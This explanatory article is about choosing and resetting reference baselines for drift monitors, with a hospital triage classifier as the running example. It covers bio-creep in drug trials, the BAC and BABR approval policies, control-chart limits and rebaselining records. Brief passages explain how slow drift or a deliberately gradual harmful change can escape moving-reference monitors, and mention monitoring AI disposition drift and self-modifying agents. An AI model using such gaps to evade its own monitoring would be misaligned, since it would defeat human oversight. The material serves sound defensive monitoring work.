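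That judgement is safe because the bank compares each sample with the one used to develop the model. If it instead reset the reference every month, and the share of men rose by half a point each time, men would go from 50% to 80% of customers in five years. No monthly PSI would exceed 0.0002, but the PSI against the original sample would be 0.42.

Drift can also accumulate when someone must examine each change before a reset. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a chest X-ray monitor whose reference was replaced on January 1, 2021, with data from the previous three months. It recommends replacing the reference once a drift has stabilised and been audited. In the sodium example, the drift never stabilises, but an auditor who looked only at the latest four weeks could easily think it had.

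At smaller hospitals, with 500 patients per window, the chance of detecting a four-week shift falls to 24%, so most comparisons find nothing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether further training has changed traits such as a model's acceptance of human oversight, is a good example of how to report these null results. When it detects no change, it states how large a change it could have missed.

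The same calculation is a reason to keep the January data. With 2,450 patients per window, the margin of error for one comparison is about 0.056 standard deviations. If the hospital drew fresh samples for all thirteen comparisons and added up the differences, the margin for the year would be 0.20. A direct comparison with January still has a margin of 0.056, and by December the shift is large enough to detect with about 15 patients per window.

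### Experiments with slow change

Few experiments test fixed and moving references on the same slow drift. Hinder and colleagues tested only abrupt changes, and Pullu and colleagues tested their two kinds of reference on different data. The closest comparison comes from public health. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to real daily counts from emergency departments around Seattle. They started each outbreak on 183 different dates and set every algorithm to raise one alert per 100 days on the unaltered data.

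Two of the algorithms differed only in the position of a seven-day baseline. The one whose baseline ended the day before the count under test detected 34% of outbreaks, while the one whose baseline ended two days earlier detected 39%. The earlier baseline probably helps because it excludes the first days of an outbreak. A regression model with a three-year baseline detected 54%, but it also corrected for weekdays, months and holidays, so the longer baseline may explain only part of its lead. None of the algorithms reliably detected slowly growing outbreaks.

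*Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA* (Wang, Kruger and Irwin, 2005) describes a monitor that keeps updating a statistical model of a process but compares each new observation with the model from N steps earlier. This similarly improved the detection of slow drifts in chemical plants.

A lagged baseline can still miss slow, steady drift, because the difference between the two windows settles at the drift rate multiplied by the time between their midpoints, however long the drift continues. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation quality, checks for slow decline by comparing the average score of the past 7 days with that of the past 30. The windows' midpoints are 11.5 days apart, and the check issues a warning when the gap reaches 1.0 point. If each day contributes equally, a score that fell by 0.08 points a day would produce a gap of only 0.92,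 so it could lose 4.8 points over 60 days without a warning from this check. *MOSS* also tracks how often individual results trigger alerts, which might reveal the decline.

An adversary could exploit the same weakness by making a harmful change slowly enough. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on quantum communication, acknowledges this risk for its own moving references. It therefore also uses fixed references, although harmless drift makes those less sensitive.

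A fixed reference can also miss slow change if the drift has had little time to accumulate. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained agents to control four simulated robots and used neural networks to predict their next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings and checked whether the prediction error rose above its earlier level. The share of episodes in which the drift was detected rose from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. Hong concludes that slower drift is absorbed as normal variation. But each episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, so slower drift also produced a smaller total change, and the detectors might have caught slower drift in longer episodes. None of the detectors caught an error that swung back and forth around zero, even at the highest strength tested.

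The choice of what to monitor also matters, because an error rate can return to its old level after both the data and the model have changed. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment that used CUSUM to compare the errors of an adaptive random forest with a fixed expected rate. At the middle of three alarm thresholds, the monitor missed 8% of the changes that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. The forest relearned so quickly after the larger changes that its errors fell again before the monitor had counted enough of them to raise an alarm. These changes were abrupt, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens with slow drift.

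## What happens when each update is tested against the last approved version?

The classifier's supplier replaces the model every month, and each time the hospital must decide whether the new version is good enough to use. The obvious approach is to compare it with the version already in use. Drug developers have long made similar comparisons, and statisticians call the gradual decline that can result "bio-creep".

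### Bio-creep in drug trials

When a treatment already prevents deaths or serious illness, researchers usually can't ethically give patients a placebo instead, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug often doesn't need to work better, because it may be cheaper, safer or easier to take. Researchers therefore run a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin in advance, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for the difference between the two drugs rules out a larger loss.

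Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, considers an antibiotic that cures 80% of patients. In a 300-patient trial with a margin of 15 percentage points, a new antibiotic can pass even if its observed cure rate is 5.9 points lower. One that is truly 10 points worse has an 18% chance of passing. By the same arithmetic, one that is truly 2 points worse has about an 80% chance.

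The new antibiotic may then become the comparator for the next one. Fleming warns that loose margins could let ineffective drugs onto the market after two or three generations of trials. His main example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with fever and low white blood cell counts. The first won approval in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second had the same success rate as the first, 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second drug, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −12 to −0.1 percentage points. In 2001 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this evidence inadequate. With a margin of 15 or 20 percentage points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have qualified even if it was slightly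 worse than voriconazole.

One safeguard is to derive the margin from the existing drug's proven benefit over a placebo. Fleming shows how this works for bivalirudin, a drug used when doctors open blocked heart arteries. Earlier trials of the standard drug found that the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure were 1.82 times as high without it, with a confidence interval from 1.40 to 2.32. The margin is based on the cautious end of that interval, 1.40, and allows the new drug to lose half the benefit. Half of 1.40 on a logarithmic scale is √1.40, so the margin is about 1.19. The bivalirudin trial could not rule out odds 1.32 times as high as on the standard drug, so bivalirudin would have failed.

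This calculation assumes that the standard drug still works as well as it did in the old trials (the constancy assumption). If bacteria have become resistant to the standard antibiotic, a new one may match it only because neither works. Even so, the old placebo data link each trial to the start of the chain. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention trials, recommends keeping that link now that several similar drugs compete.

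### How often chains of trials go wrong

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of eleven trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo. Each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one, normally the one with the largest estimated effect. To pass, the new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's estimated benefit over the placebo.

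Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant. Between 0% and 6% of chains approved at least one ineffective drug, depending on the size of the trials and the quality of the new drugs. Much of this is probably due to the statistical method, which estimates each drug's benefit over the placebo by adding up the differences along the chain and their uncertainty. Every test therefore still compares the new drug with the placebo indirectly, and the growing uncertainty makes later tests harder to pass. When the simulated analysts ignored the uncertainty about the comparator, up to 48% of chains approved an ineffective drug.

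Changes in the patient population also raised the risk. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45% over the eleven trials. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of chains, and in up to 10.2% even when the trials were largest.

The result most relevant to software comes from one setting with this shrinking group of responsive patients. No chain approved an ineffective drug when the quality of new drugs followed a fixed distribution, but 23% did when new drugs were, on average, slightly worse than the current standard. A software update is more like the second case, because it usually modifies the current version and so tends to inherit that version's weaknesses.

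Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, reached a less reassuring result. They used the margins of 174 real trials to simulate each trial many times and calculated how often a treatment that passed was truly less effective than its comparator. In their middle scenario, 69% of the treatments entering trials were less effective, and the median probability that a treatment that passed was less effective was 56%.

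The two findings are compatible because Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that had lost nearly all their benefit, while Gladstone and Vach counted any loss. Gladstone and Vach's result also depends heavily on their assumption that 69% of treatments entering trials were less effective. When they assumed only half were, the average probability fell from 52% to 36%. But small losses that pass more often than not can still produce bio-creep if each treatment then becomes the next comparator.

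Poorly run trials make it easier for worse treatments to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the groups become more alike, and the probability of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Random labelling errors could have a similar effect in a test of two classifiers, because they hide part of the difference between the classifiers.

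### An acceptance rule for software updates

Bio-creep could happen much faster in software. A drug company needs years for each trial, but the hospital's supplier can propose a new version every month. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this risk in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They assumed that a regulator first approves a procedure for judging updates, and that the manufacturer then releases any update that passes.

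Their rule compares a candidate f′ with a reference model f on several measures of performance, called endpoints. The candidate is acceptable if

mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − ε for every endpoint k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one

where mₖ is the model's score on endpoint k and ε is the non-inferiority margin. In words, no endpoint may be worse by more than the margin, and at least one must be better. A manufacturer can then trade a small loss on one endpoint for a gain on another.

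Suppose January's classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, so it correctly clears 80 of every 100 patients who can wait. The margin is 0.05. The first update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125. The second raises sensitivity by 0.0125 and lowers specificity by 0.025. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 0.0125. If the supplier repeats this pattern for a year, the twelfth update has a sensitivity of 0.825 and a specificity of 0.725. The hospital now misses 175 of every 1,000 urgent patients instead of 100, although every update met the rule.

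If the margin were zero, a series of truly acceptable updates could never end below its starting point, because none of them could lower any endpoint. But the manufacturer would have to show that no endpoint had fallen at all, which takes a lot of data when the true change is close to zero.

### The policies

The rule leaves open which earlier model should serve as the reference and how much evidence the manufacturer needs. The study compares six policies:

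- Fixed keeps the first model and approves no updates.
- Blind approves every update.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the first model, at the 5% significance level.
- Reset tests each candidate against the last approved version, also at the 5% level.
- BAC tests each candidate against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR works like BAC but allows more risk after proven improvements.

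Under the Reset policy, each newly approved version becomes the baseline for testing the next update. The Baseline policy keeps the original baseline throughout, and a manufacturer could defend this by arguing that the law only requires a product to work better than going without it.

### How BAC tests a candidate

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest. In the simulations, BAC kept the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time steps to at most 0.2. It handles each candidate as follows:

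1. The developer submits the candidate. All tests use data collected after that point, because the developer may have trained the candidate on anything collected earlier.
2. The policy assigns the candidate an error allowance, the highest probability of a wrong approval that it will tolerate. The allowances counted within the window may add up to no more than 0.2.
3. The policy tests the candidate against the oldest approved version. If the candidate passes, it faces the next oldest, and so on up to the version in use. The sequence stops at the first failure.
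4. A candidate that fails can try again at the next time step, when more data are available, until its waiting time runs out. All these attempts share the same allowance.
5. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the candidate must pass a test against that one too.
6. A candidate that passes every test goes into use. Whatever the outcome, its allowance becomes available again once its tests have left the window.

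Each test in step 3 can use the candidate's full allowance. A candidate that is unacceptable compared with, say, the third approved version can be approved only if it wrongly passes that test, and the probability of this is at most the allowance. Testing against more old versions therefore doesn't raise the risk of a bad approval, although it gives good candidates more chances to fail. Starting with the oldest version helps when the software has been improving, because the oldest is then the easiest to beat.

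In the hospital example, BAC would probably accept the first update eventually, since its specificity is better than January's and its sensitivity is within the margin. It would be very unlikely to accept the second, which is worse than January's version on both endpoints. Unless a test wrongly approves an update, no approved version can fall more than the margin below the best earlier version on any endpoint. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* addresses bio-creep in a similar way for antibiotics and other treatments that doctors would like to shorten. It compares all candidate durations within one trial, so researchers don't have to use each accepted duration as the comparator for an even shorter one.

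The 15-step window applies only to the error allowance. Even after hundreds of steps, BAC still compares each candidate with the first version. If the allowance never came back, the policy would soon use it up, and later candidates would have almost no chance of approval. But the guarantee covers each window separately, so over 200 steps it would permit an expected two or three bad approvals.

The limit also explains why BAC is slow. If a manufacturer proposes an update at every step and the policy spreads the allowance evenly, each candidate gets about 0.013. Reset uses 0.05 for each candidate, so it approves updates on less evidence.

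### How BABR earns allowance back

BABR stands for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". It gives a manufacturer more allowance when it releases a demonstrably better version. Alongside the approval tests, BABR runs a stricter series to find new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that passes a superiority test, with a margin of zero, against the previous benchmark and any candidates between the two.

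The policy then limits a ratio:

expected bad approvals in the window / (1 + expected new benchmarks in the window) ≤ 0.2

With no new benchmarks, the limit on bad approvals is 0.2, the same as BAC's. One new benchmark raises it to 0.4, and two raise it to 0.6. A second ratio, with the same denominator, limits how many versions the policy wrongly labels as benchmarks.

The denominator counts benchmarks rather than approvals because the number of approvals would be easy to inflate. Two models can each be an acceptable update to the other if one has slightly better sensitivity and the other slightly better specificity. A manufacturer could alternate between them and collect approvals without improving anything. Neither model could become a new benchmark, because each is worse than the other on one endpoint.

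### Results with a stable patient population

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. Every simulated product was a classifier with sensitivity and specificity as its endpoints, and the margin was 0.05 for both. This table gives average specificities from the study's preprint. The first two columns of results are for the model in use at the end of the run, and the last two are averages over the whole run.

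| Policy | Deteriorating proposals (final) | Rising and falling proposals (final) | Retraining on more data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| Blind | not reported | 0.712 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
| Reset | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| BAC | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.757 |

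The first simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. Over 200 steps, the developer proposed models with the same pattern of gains and losses as in the hospital example. Under Reset, specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. Under BAC, which approved about one update on average, they ended at 0.781 and 0.778. BAC made no bad approvals in 50 runs, but with so few runs, the true share of runs with a bad approval could be as high as about 6%.

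Reset approved only about nine of the 200 proposals, because each had to show a small gain at the 5% significance level. If the proposals came monthly, the decline of about seven points would take almost 17 years. In the hospital example, where every acceptable update goes through, a slightly larger decline takes one year. The significance test slows bio-creep considerably, but collecting more data would weaken this protection, because each proposal really is acceptable compared with the current version and a more powerful test would approve it more often. Chains of bioequivalence studies have the same problem.

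A manufacturer could produce such a series in good faith by simplifying the model, switching to cheaper measurements or repeatedly overfitting to its training data. But the researchers acknowledge that a manufacturer is unlikely to submit only bad updates, so the first simulation shows that Reset can fail badly but doesn't estimate how often it would.

In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved every ten steps. Reset did best, ending at 0.801, while Baseline ended at 0.749. Their averages over the whole run were 0.790 and 0.765. Once the product had improved, the first model was easy to beat, so Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many that were better than the first model but worse than the version in use. Reset resisted the declines, probably because the proposals got worse on both endpoints at once, with no gain on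 one to offset the loss on the other.

Comparing a candidate only with the original is therefore not enough. In the hospital, comparing with January alone would allow sensitivity to rise to 0.95 and then fall back to 0.90. BAC did well in both simulations because it compares each candidate with the original and every later version. Its final specificity was within 0.006 of the best result in the first simulation and within 0.002 in the second.

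### What the extra caution costs

Testing against every earlier version delays good updates. In the third simulation, the developer retrained the same kind of model as data accumulated. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a specificity between 0.954 and 0.958, but some reached that level sooner. Averaged over the 40 steps, BAC's specificity was 2.1 points lower than Reset's and 7.0 points lower than Blind's. The gap at the end was small because a cautious policy that rejects a minor improvement can approve a larger one later.

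Catching up was harder in the fourth simulation because each candidate was four points better than the version in use on both endpoints, so waiting didn't produce a bigger improvement. On average over 20 steps, specificity was 1.7 points lower under BAC than under Reset and 1.3 points lower under BABR, so BABR beat BAC by only 0.4 points, even in conditions that suited it. In the third simulation, improvements came too slowly for BABR to find many benchmarks, and it did no better than BAC.

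The study is inconsistent about how much performance BABR loses relative to Reset. The preprint's text gives the difference between their final models as 4% on average, but its table lists a final specificity and sensitivity of 0.802 for both. The version published in *Biometrics* in 2021 repeats the 4% in its text. The table's figures are consistent with each other. The first model starts at about 0.68, three improvements of four points bring it to 0.80, and every policy that allows updates ends there. On those figures, BABR reaches the same level as Reset but takes longer, so the 1.3-point gap in the averages is the better measure of the performance loss.

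In the first simulation, bio-creep left Reset's average specificity over 200 steps 2.0 points below BAC's, about as much as BAC lost to Reset through caution in the third and fourth simulations. But BAC's loss shrank as it caught up, while Reset's had reached more than six points by the end and would have kept growing as long as the proposals continued to deteriorate. That favours BAC for software that will stay in use for a long time. If most updates are large, real improvements, Reset's faster approvals may be worth more.

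### When the versions change places

The first four simulations assume a stable population, although many manufacturers update their models because patients or hospitals have changed. The fifth simulation tests BAC under three conditions. In all three, the candidate is worse than the current version on average over time.

When performance didn't change over time, BAC almost never approved a candidate. The same was true when both models' performance rose and fell together, because the candidate was always the worse model and the tests still showed this.

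BAC failed when the two models' performance rose and fell at opposite times, because a test could approve the candidate while it was only temporarily better. BAC ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for Fixed, which kept the first model throughout. These final figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the run ended when the first model was doing well. Averaged over all 100 steps, specificity was 0.687 for BAC and 0.711 for Fixed, a difference of 2.4 percentage points.

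Something similar could happen in the hospital if one version did better during the influenza season and another did better in summer. A test in either season would favour the version that did better then, and wouldn't show which was better over a year. Comparing a candidate with every earlier version doesn't solve this, because all the comparisons use the same few weeks of data.

The published version recommends checking whether the models' relative merits are stable before relying on BAC or BABR. A manufacturer could track a moving average of every proposed model's scores and see whether the scores, or at least their order, stay the same. This would require continuing to run the old and rejected versions on new data.

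### Later work and remaining limits

Two commentaries in the same journal raised further difficulties with using such policies in practice. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) replied in *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”*, agreeing that their methods would need substantial extensions. They maintained their main point that seemingly harmless policies can allow bio-creep even when the data are representative and the population is stable.

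One difficulty is getting correct labels. The simulations assume the software's predictions don't change the outcomes used to judge it. A triage classifier could easily violate this assumption. If it flags a patient and doctors treat that patient early, the emergency that would have confirmed the prediction may never happen. A new version could then look worse or better because of decisions doctors made using the old one.

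*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses changing populations. It notes that methods like BAC control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout, and it calls for methods that can find good updates when these conditions don't hold. The FDA describes a follow-on research project to design approval methods that protect against declining performance. Part of the project concerns reusing one central benchmark dataset, since collecting new data for every minor update may be impractical.

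Work from 2026 still uses simpler rules. The rule examined in *BRIDGE* accepts any update with a higher validation score, which amounts to Reset with a margin of zero and no significance test. The zero margin rules out bio-creep through small permitted losses, but without a significance test, a worse model can score higher by chance. Lonkar's rule for AI agents that modify themselves combines elements of Reset and Baseline, using both a moving and a fixed comparator. The fixed comparator limits the total loss on protected abilities, which Reset does not. Unlike BAC, the rule doesn't fully protect later improvements, because an update can give up earlier gains on one ability if it improves another.

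Even BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing improvement. Feng and her co-authors therefore suggest that experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

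## When is it right to reset the reference?

Teams can replace the reference at a full expert review every couple of years, when they accept an update, when they have explained an alarm, when a change has lasted long enough, or whenever an operator chooses to. These triggers require very different amounts of evidence. Manufacturers have faced the same decision for decades, and some of their rules also work for AI monitors.

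### Setting limits and then applying them

Statistical process control is a set of methods for telling real changes in a process from ordinary variation. Its main tool is the control chart, on which staff plot a measurement over time against an upper and a lower limit. In Phase I, they collect data while the process is running acceptably and use them to calculate the limits. In Phase II, they compare each new point with those limits, which usually stay fixed. Phase I creates the reference, so resetting it means repeating Phase I.

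For a chart of single values, the limits are

average ± 3 · (average moving range) / 1.128

The moving range is the size of the difference between one value and the next. Dividing its average by 1.128 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose the hospital plots the weekly share of patients aged 75 or over. With 500 patients a week and a true share of 20%, chance alone makes consecutive weeks differ by about two percentage points on average. The limits are then 14.7% and 25.3%, so a week at 26% falls outside them.

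### Published conditions for recalculating

Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, gives four questions and credits them to Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

1. Do the data behave in a distinctly different way from before?
2. Does anyone know the reason?
3. Is the new behaviour desirable?
4. Do people intend and expect it to continue?

If all four answers are yes, staff should revise the limits, using only data collected since the change. If the first answer is no, they don't need new limits. If the second or fourth is no, they should look for the cause of the change. If the third is no, they should remove that cause.

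The hospital's miscalibrated sodium analyser fails this test. At first nobody knows why the readings are rising, and once the cause is known, the hospital should recalibrate the analyser instead of resetting the reference. The new care home is less clear-cut. The change is distinct, has a known cause and will last, but it makes little sense to ask whether a change in patients' ages is desirable. A better third question for an AI monitor is whether the system still meets its acceptance criterion under the new conditions. To answer it, the hospital needs outcomes for some of the new patients.

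NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for English health service staff, has a shorter flow chart. Staff recalculate the limits if the data show a statistically significant improvement or deterioration, they can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and it has lasted for "an appropriate number of data points". The change doesn't have to be welcome. Suppose the supplier's July update lowers sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 and it stays there. The hospital could find that all three conditions are met and draw new limits around 0.85. Under Wheeler's rule, it would instead get the update fixed or withdrawn.

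The practitioner site iSixSigma advises staff to fix a process that has got worse and keep the old limits, but to recompute the limits from later data if they can't fix it and the change is permanent. Recomputing makes sense for the alarm, because limits around 0.90 would be little help in detecting a further fall from 0.85. The hospital can therefore centre its alarm on 0.85, but it should keep the acceptance criterion at 0.90 and record that the classifier falls short of it.

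The NHS guide uses dice to show what happens when people reset too late or too early. The rolls represent successful patient outcomes, so high numbers are good. The first 15 points are ordinary rolls. The next 12 have 20 added, as if a new treatment pathway had worked. The last three are rolls of a die with only the faces 4, 5 and 6, plus 10, so outcomes fall to between 14 and 16.

With average rolls, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 9 for the first period. An analyst who never recalculates sees the last three points well above that limit and may think all is well. An analyst who recalculates from the start of the new pathway gets limits of about 18 and 29, and the last three points fall below the lower limit. A third analyst resets too early, using only the first four points after the improvement. That chart signals unusual results in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although nothing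 about the dice had changed.

### Comparing the triggers

The table applies four triggers to the harmless change caused by the care home and to the faulty analyser.

| Trigger | Care home: share of older patients settles at 26% | Analyser: error grows every week |
|---|---|---|
| A date, such as each January | The alarm stays on until January | The new reference contains up to a year of error |
| Each accepted monthly update | The alarm stops within a month, even if nobody has investigated | Each reset absorbs another month of error |
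| An alarm with a known, acceptable cause | The team resets after checking the classifier on the new patients | The team keeps the reference and recalibrates the analyser |
| A lasting shift | The reset follows after enough weeks at the new level | The reference can follow the error upwards |

Resetting the reference on a set date requires the least evidence, because the date arrives whatever the system is doing. Climatology shows how to do this safely. Weather services compare current conditions with climate normals, which are averages over 30 years. According to guidelines from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2017), normals indicate the conditions people should expect now and provide a stable benchmark for long-term change. One period could serve both uses in a stable climate, but in a warming climate a recent period predicts better and an older one is a better benchmark.

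WMO therefore keeps two references. Countries update the standard normals every ten years, and WMO now collects them for 1991–2020. It has kept 1961–1990 as the benchmark for assessing long-term climate change. Suppose a weather station averaged 10.0 °C in the older period and 11.0 °C in the newer one. A year at 10.8 °C is cooler than people there should now expect, but warmer than the benchmark. Both comparisons are useful, and the second requires the old normal.

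WMO also requires valid values from at least 24 of the 30 years to calculate a normal for a given month. Changes in the data should reflect the climate, so if a station has moved or replaced its instruments, its records may need to be adjusted. By the same logic, the hospital should correct its sodium readings before using them in any new reference.

A scheduled date can also prompt a review without forcing a reset. A reader commenting on Wheeler's *When Should We Compute New Limits?* (2012) describes customers who find that a supplier's control charts have become "industrial wallpaper" and then make all their suppliers review limits on a schedule. The reader objects to this, and a schedule is a poor rule for changing limits, but it does make somebody look at the chart.

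An accepted update has passed its test, but that doesn't show how it will perform in use. AWS recommends setting performance baselines from initial production data and notes that actual performance may differ from the release criteria. If the classifier needs a sensitivity of 0.90 for release but reaches only 0.86 in its first weeks on the wards, a baseline from those weeks makes 0.86 normal. The software vendor Advantive advises manufacturers to plot new data against the old limits after a planned change, and to reset the limits only once they see a lasting difference. Its example is costly new equipment that may not improve quality, which an immediate reset would make harder to see.

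Requiring a known cause is safer, but people can settle on the wrong explanation. Anyone who wants to clear an alarm can usually find some recent event to blame, and a real cause may account for only part of the change. The hospital can check whether the new care home would produce a change as large as the one it sees. If 100 of its 500 weekly patients were 75 or older and the home sends another 40, all in that age group, the share becomes 140 out of 540, or 26%. If the home sends only 15, the share should be about 22%, so an observed share of 26% would mean something else has changed too.

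A rule about lasting shifts requires evidence that the level has really moved. The R package autospc automatically recalculates limits after such shifts. By default, it uses a run of eight points to identify a shift and a minimum period of 21 points. If nothing has changed, the chance that eight given points all fall on the same side of the centre line is about 1 in 128. However, persistence is weak evidence that a change is acceptable, because a fault that nobody repairs also persists. Detectors that reset themselves after an alarm do so without checking whether the change lasts.

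When an operator makes the choice, the organisation decides how much evidence is needed. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, offers fixed and sliding references, which it calls static and rolling baselines. Its documentation recommends static baselines from pre-production data for most uses, and rolling ones for seasonal or evolving data. It lists automatic adaptation to gradual change as a feature of rolling baselines, but that adaptation would hide the fault in the hospital's analyser.

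Operators who can reset a baseline often do. GAO surveyed a random sample of 180 major federal computing projects and estimated that 48% of all such projects had changed their baseline, about half of them more than once. One housing project had done so seven times. Agencies attributed the most recent change to new requirements, objectives or scope for 55% of projects, to funding changes for 44%, and to overruns caused by the project's own performance for only 4%. Those answers may be accurate, but they came from the agencies running the projects, which had little reason to volunteer that their own performance had caused overruns.

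### Technical risks of a new reference

A justified reset can still produce a bad reference if the sample is too small. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated 100,000 charts for each of several scenarios. Every sample contained five measurements, and the intended false-alarm rate was 0.27% of samples. Charts that used 2,000 samples to set their limits achieved that rate. With only five samples, the average rate was 1.17%, but a tenth of the charts had rates below about 0.05% and another tenth had rates above 3%.

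Both extremes are a problem, because a chart that almost never raises a false alarm probably has limits so wide that it also misses real changes. If the hospital tracked 40 measurements every week, it would get about 6 false alarms a year with the large reference and 24 with the small one, at the average rates.

Experts disagree about how much data is enough. Wheeler writes that limits "begin to solidify" with 15 to 20 values and that there is little point in revising them after 50. Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues report that guaranteeing a chart's false-alarm performance with a chosen probability can take hundreds or thousands of samples. Wheeler has a different aim, which is to help people improve a process, and someone who knows the process can often recognise a false alarm. The guarantee matters more for a monitor that checks hundreds of features automatically.

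The new reference may also contain data from a system that was already drifting. In another set of simulations, Huberts and colleagues started with 200 good samples and updated the chart's limits as new data arrived. The process occasionally shifted by half a standard deviation and stayed there until the chart raised an alarm. If the simulated operator could find the cause, trace when the shift began and remove the affected data, the final chart performed as well as one that used 2,000 good samples from the start.

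When the operator relied on the chart alone, the final false-alarm rate roughly doubled, to 0.58%. The chart also caught only 1.7% of the shifted samples while the limits were updating, compared with 2.8% when the operator knew the cause. With contaminated limits, the chart was more likely to treat shifted samples as normal and to flag normal ones. Huberts and colleagues recommend updating limits when people know the reason for an alarm and can trace its origin. Otherwise, the best strategy depends on the type of chart and the size of the shift. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) return to undetected shifts in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* and propose a more cautious way of updating.

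The formula for the limits also affects this risk. Suppose the hospital builds a reference from a year in which the share of older patients was 20% for the first six months and 26% for the rest. The ordinary standard deviation treats the jump as part of the normal spread, which gives limits of about 12% and 34%. The moving range counts the jump only once, in the week it happened, and gives limits of about 17% and 29%. A later rise to 32% would raise an alarm only with the moving-range limits. This is why the NHS guide and Wheeler both insist on calculating the spread from consecutive differences. The method doesn't help with slow drift, because the average still moves and each weekly difference is tiny.

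Finally, a reset leaves the monitor with too little new data for a while. *Number of points required*, the documentation for an NHS charting tool, treats revised limits as "trial limits" until at least 12 more points are available. With weekly data, that takes 12 weeks. If the hospital also reset the chart at every monthly update, it would collect only four or five points between resets and never get past trial limits. Anything that went wrong during those weeks could become part of the next reference.

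The hospital can shorten this period. If only the level has changed, Wheeler allows staff to combine the new average with the old measure of spread. For the care home, this gives limits of 20.7% and 31.3% as soon as the hospital has a reasonable estimate of the new average. The hospital can also keep comparing new data with the old reference until the new one is ready.

### What a reset record should contain

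GAO lists five practices for a sound rebaselining policy. The policy should specify the valid reasons for rebaselining, how to develop the new baseline, who validates it and how, and who approves it. It should also require documentation of the whole decision. None of the 24 agencies GAO examined had a policy that fully met all five, and 13 of the policies did not address validation. For a monitor, a team could validate a new reference by measuring the false-alarm rate on acceptable data left out of that reference.

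Suppose the hospital reset its age reference to 26% in the spring, and the care home then opened a second wing in September. The record of the next reset might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changes | The age reference only; the classifier and its required sensitivity stay the same |
| Reason and evidence | The second wing opened on 1 September; the share of older patients has stayed near 30% for 12 weeks; sensitivity among the new patients meets the 0.90 requirement |
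| Approver | The hospital's clinical safety lead |
| New reference | Patients from 1 September to 23 November |
| Old references | The January and spring samples, both stored and still usable |
| Distance from the previous reference | 0.04, upwards |
| Distance from the assessed reference | 0.10, upwards |

The last two rows could lead to different decisions. The change since spring is below the hospital's threshold of 0.05, but the change since January is twice that. The approver should see both numbers before deciding, and may still allow the reset because the classifier works well for these patients.

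Monitoring software may store only part of this. Fiddler users cannot edit a baseline after creating it, so to change it they have to create a new one and point the monitors at that. This prevents anyone from quietly editing the old reference, though the documentation also describes a command for deleting baselines. The documented attributes of a baseline include when it was created and where its data came from, but not why it was created or who approved it. A hospital using such a product would need to record the reason and the approver elsewhere.

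The record should also reach the people who rely on the monitor. The NHS guide recommends marking changes on the chart itself, so that staff keep a "memory of changes" and don't repeat measures that didn't work. WMO asks weather services to state prominently which normal they used and to explain each update to users. When notice comes late, people can end up making decisions with outdated information. GAO found that the US Navy's DD(X) destroyer programme set a new baseline in April 2002 but did not report it to Congress until April 2003, after lawmakers had passed the next defence budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the Department of Defense must now include any revised baseline in the programme's next report to Congress.

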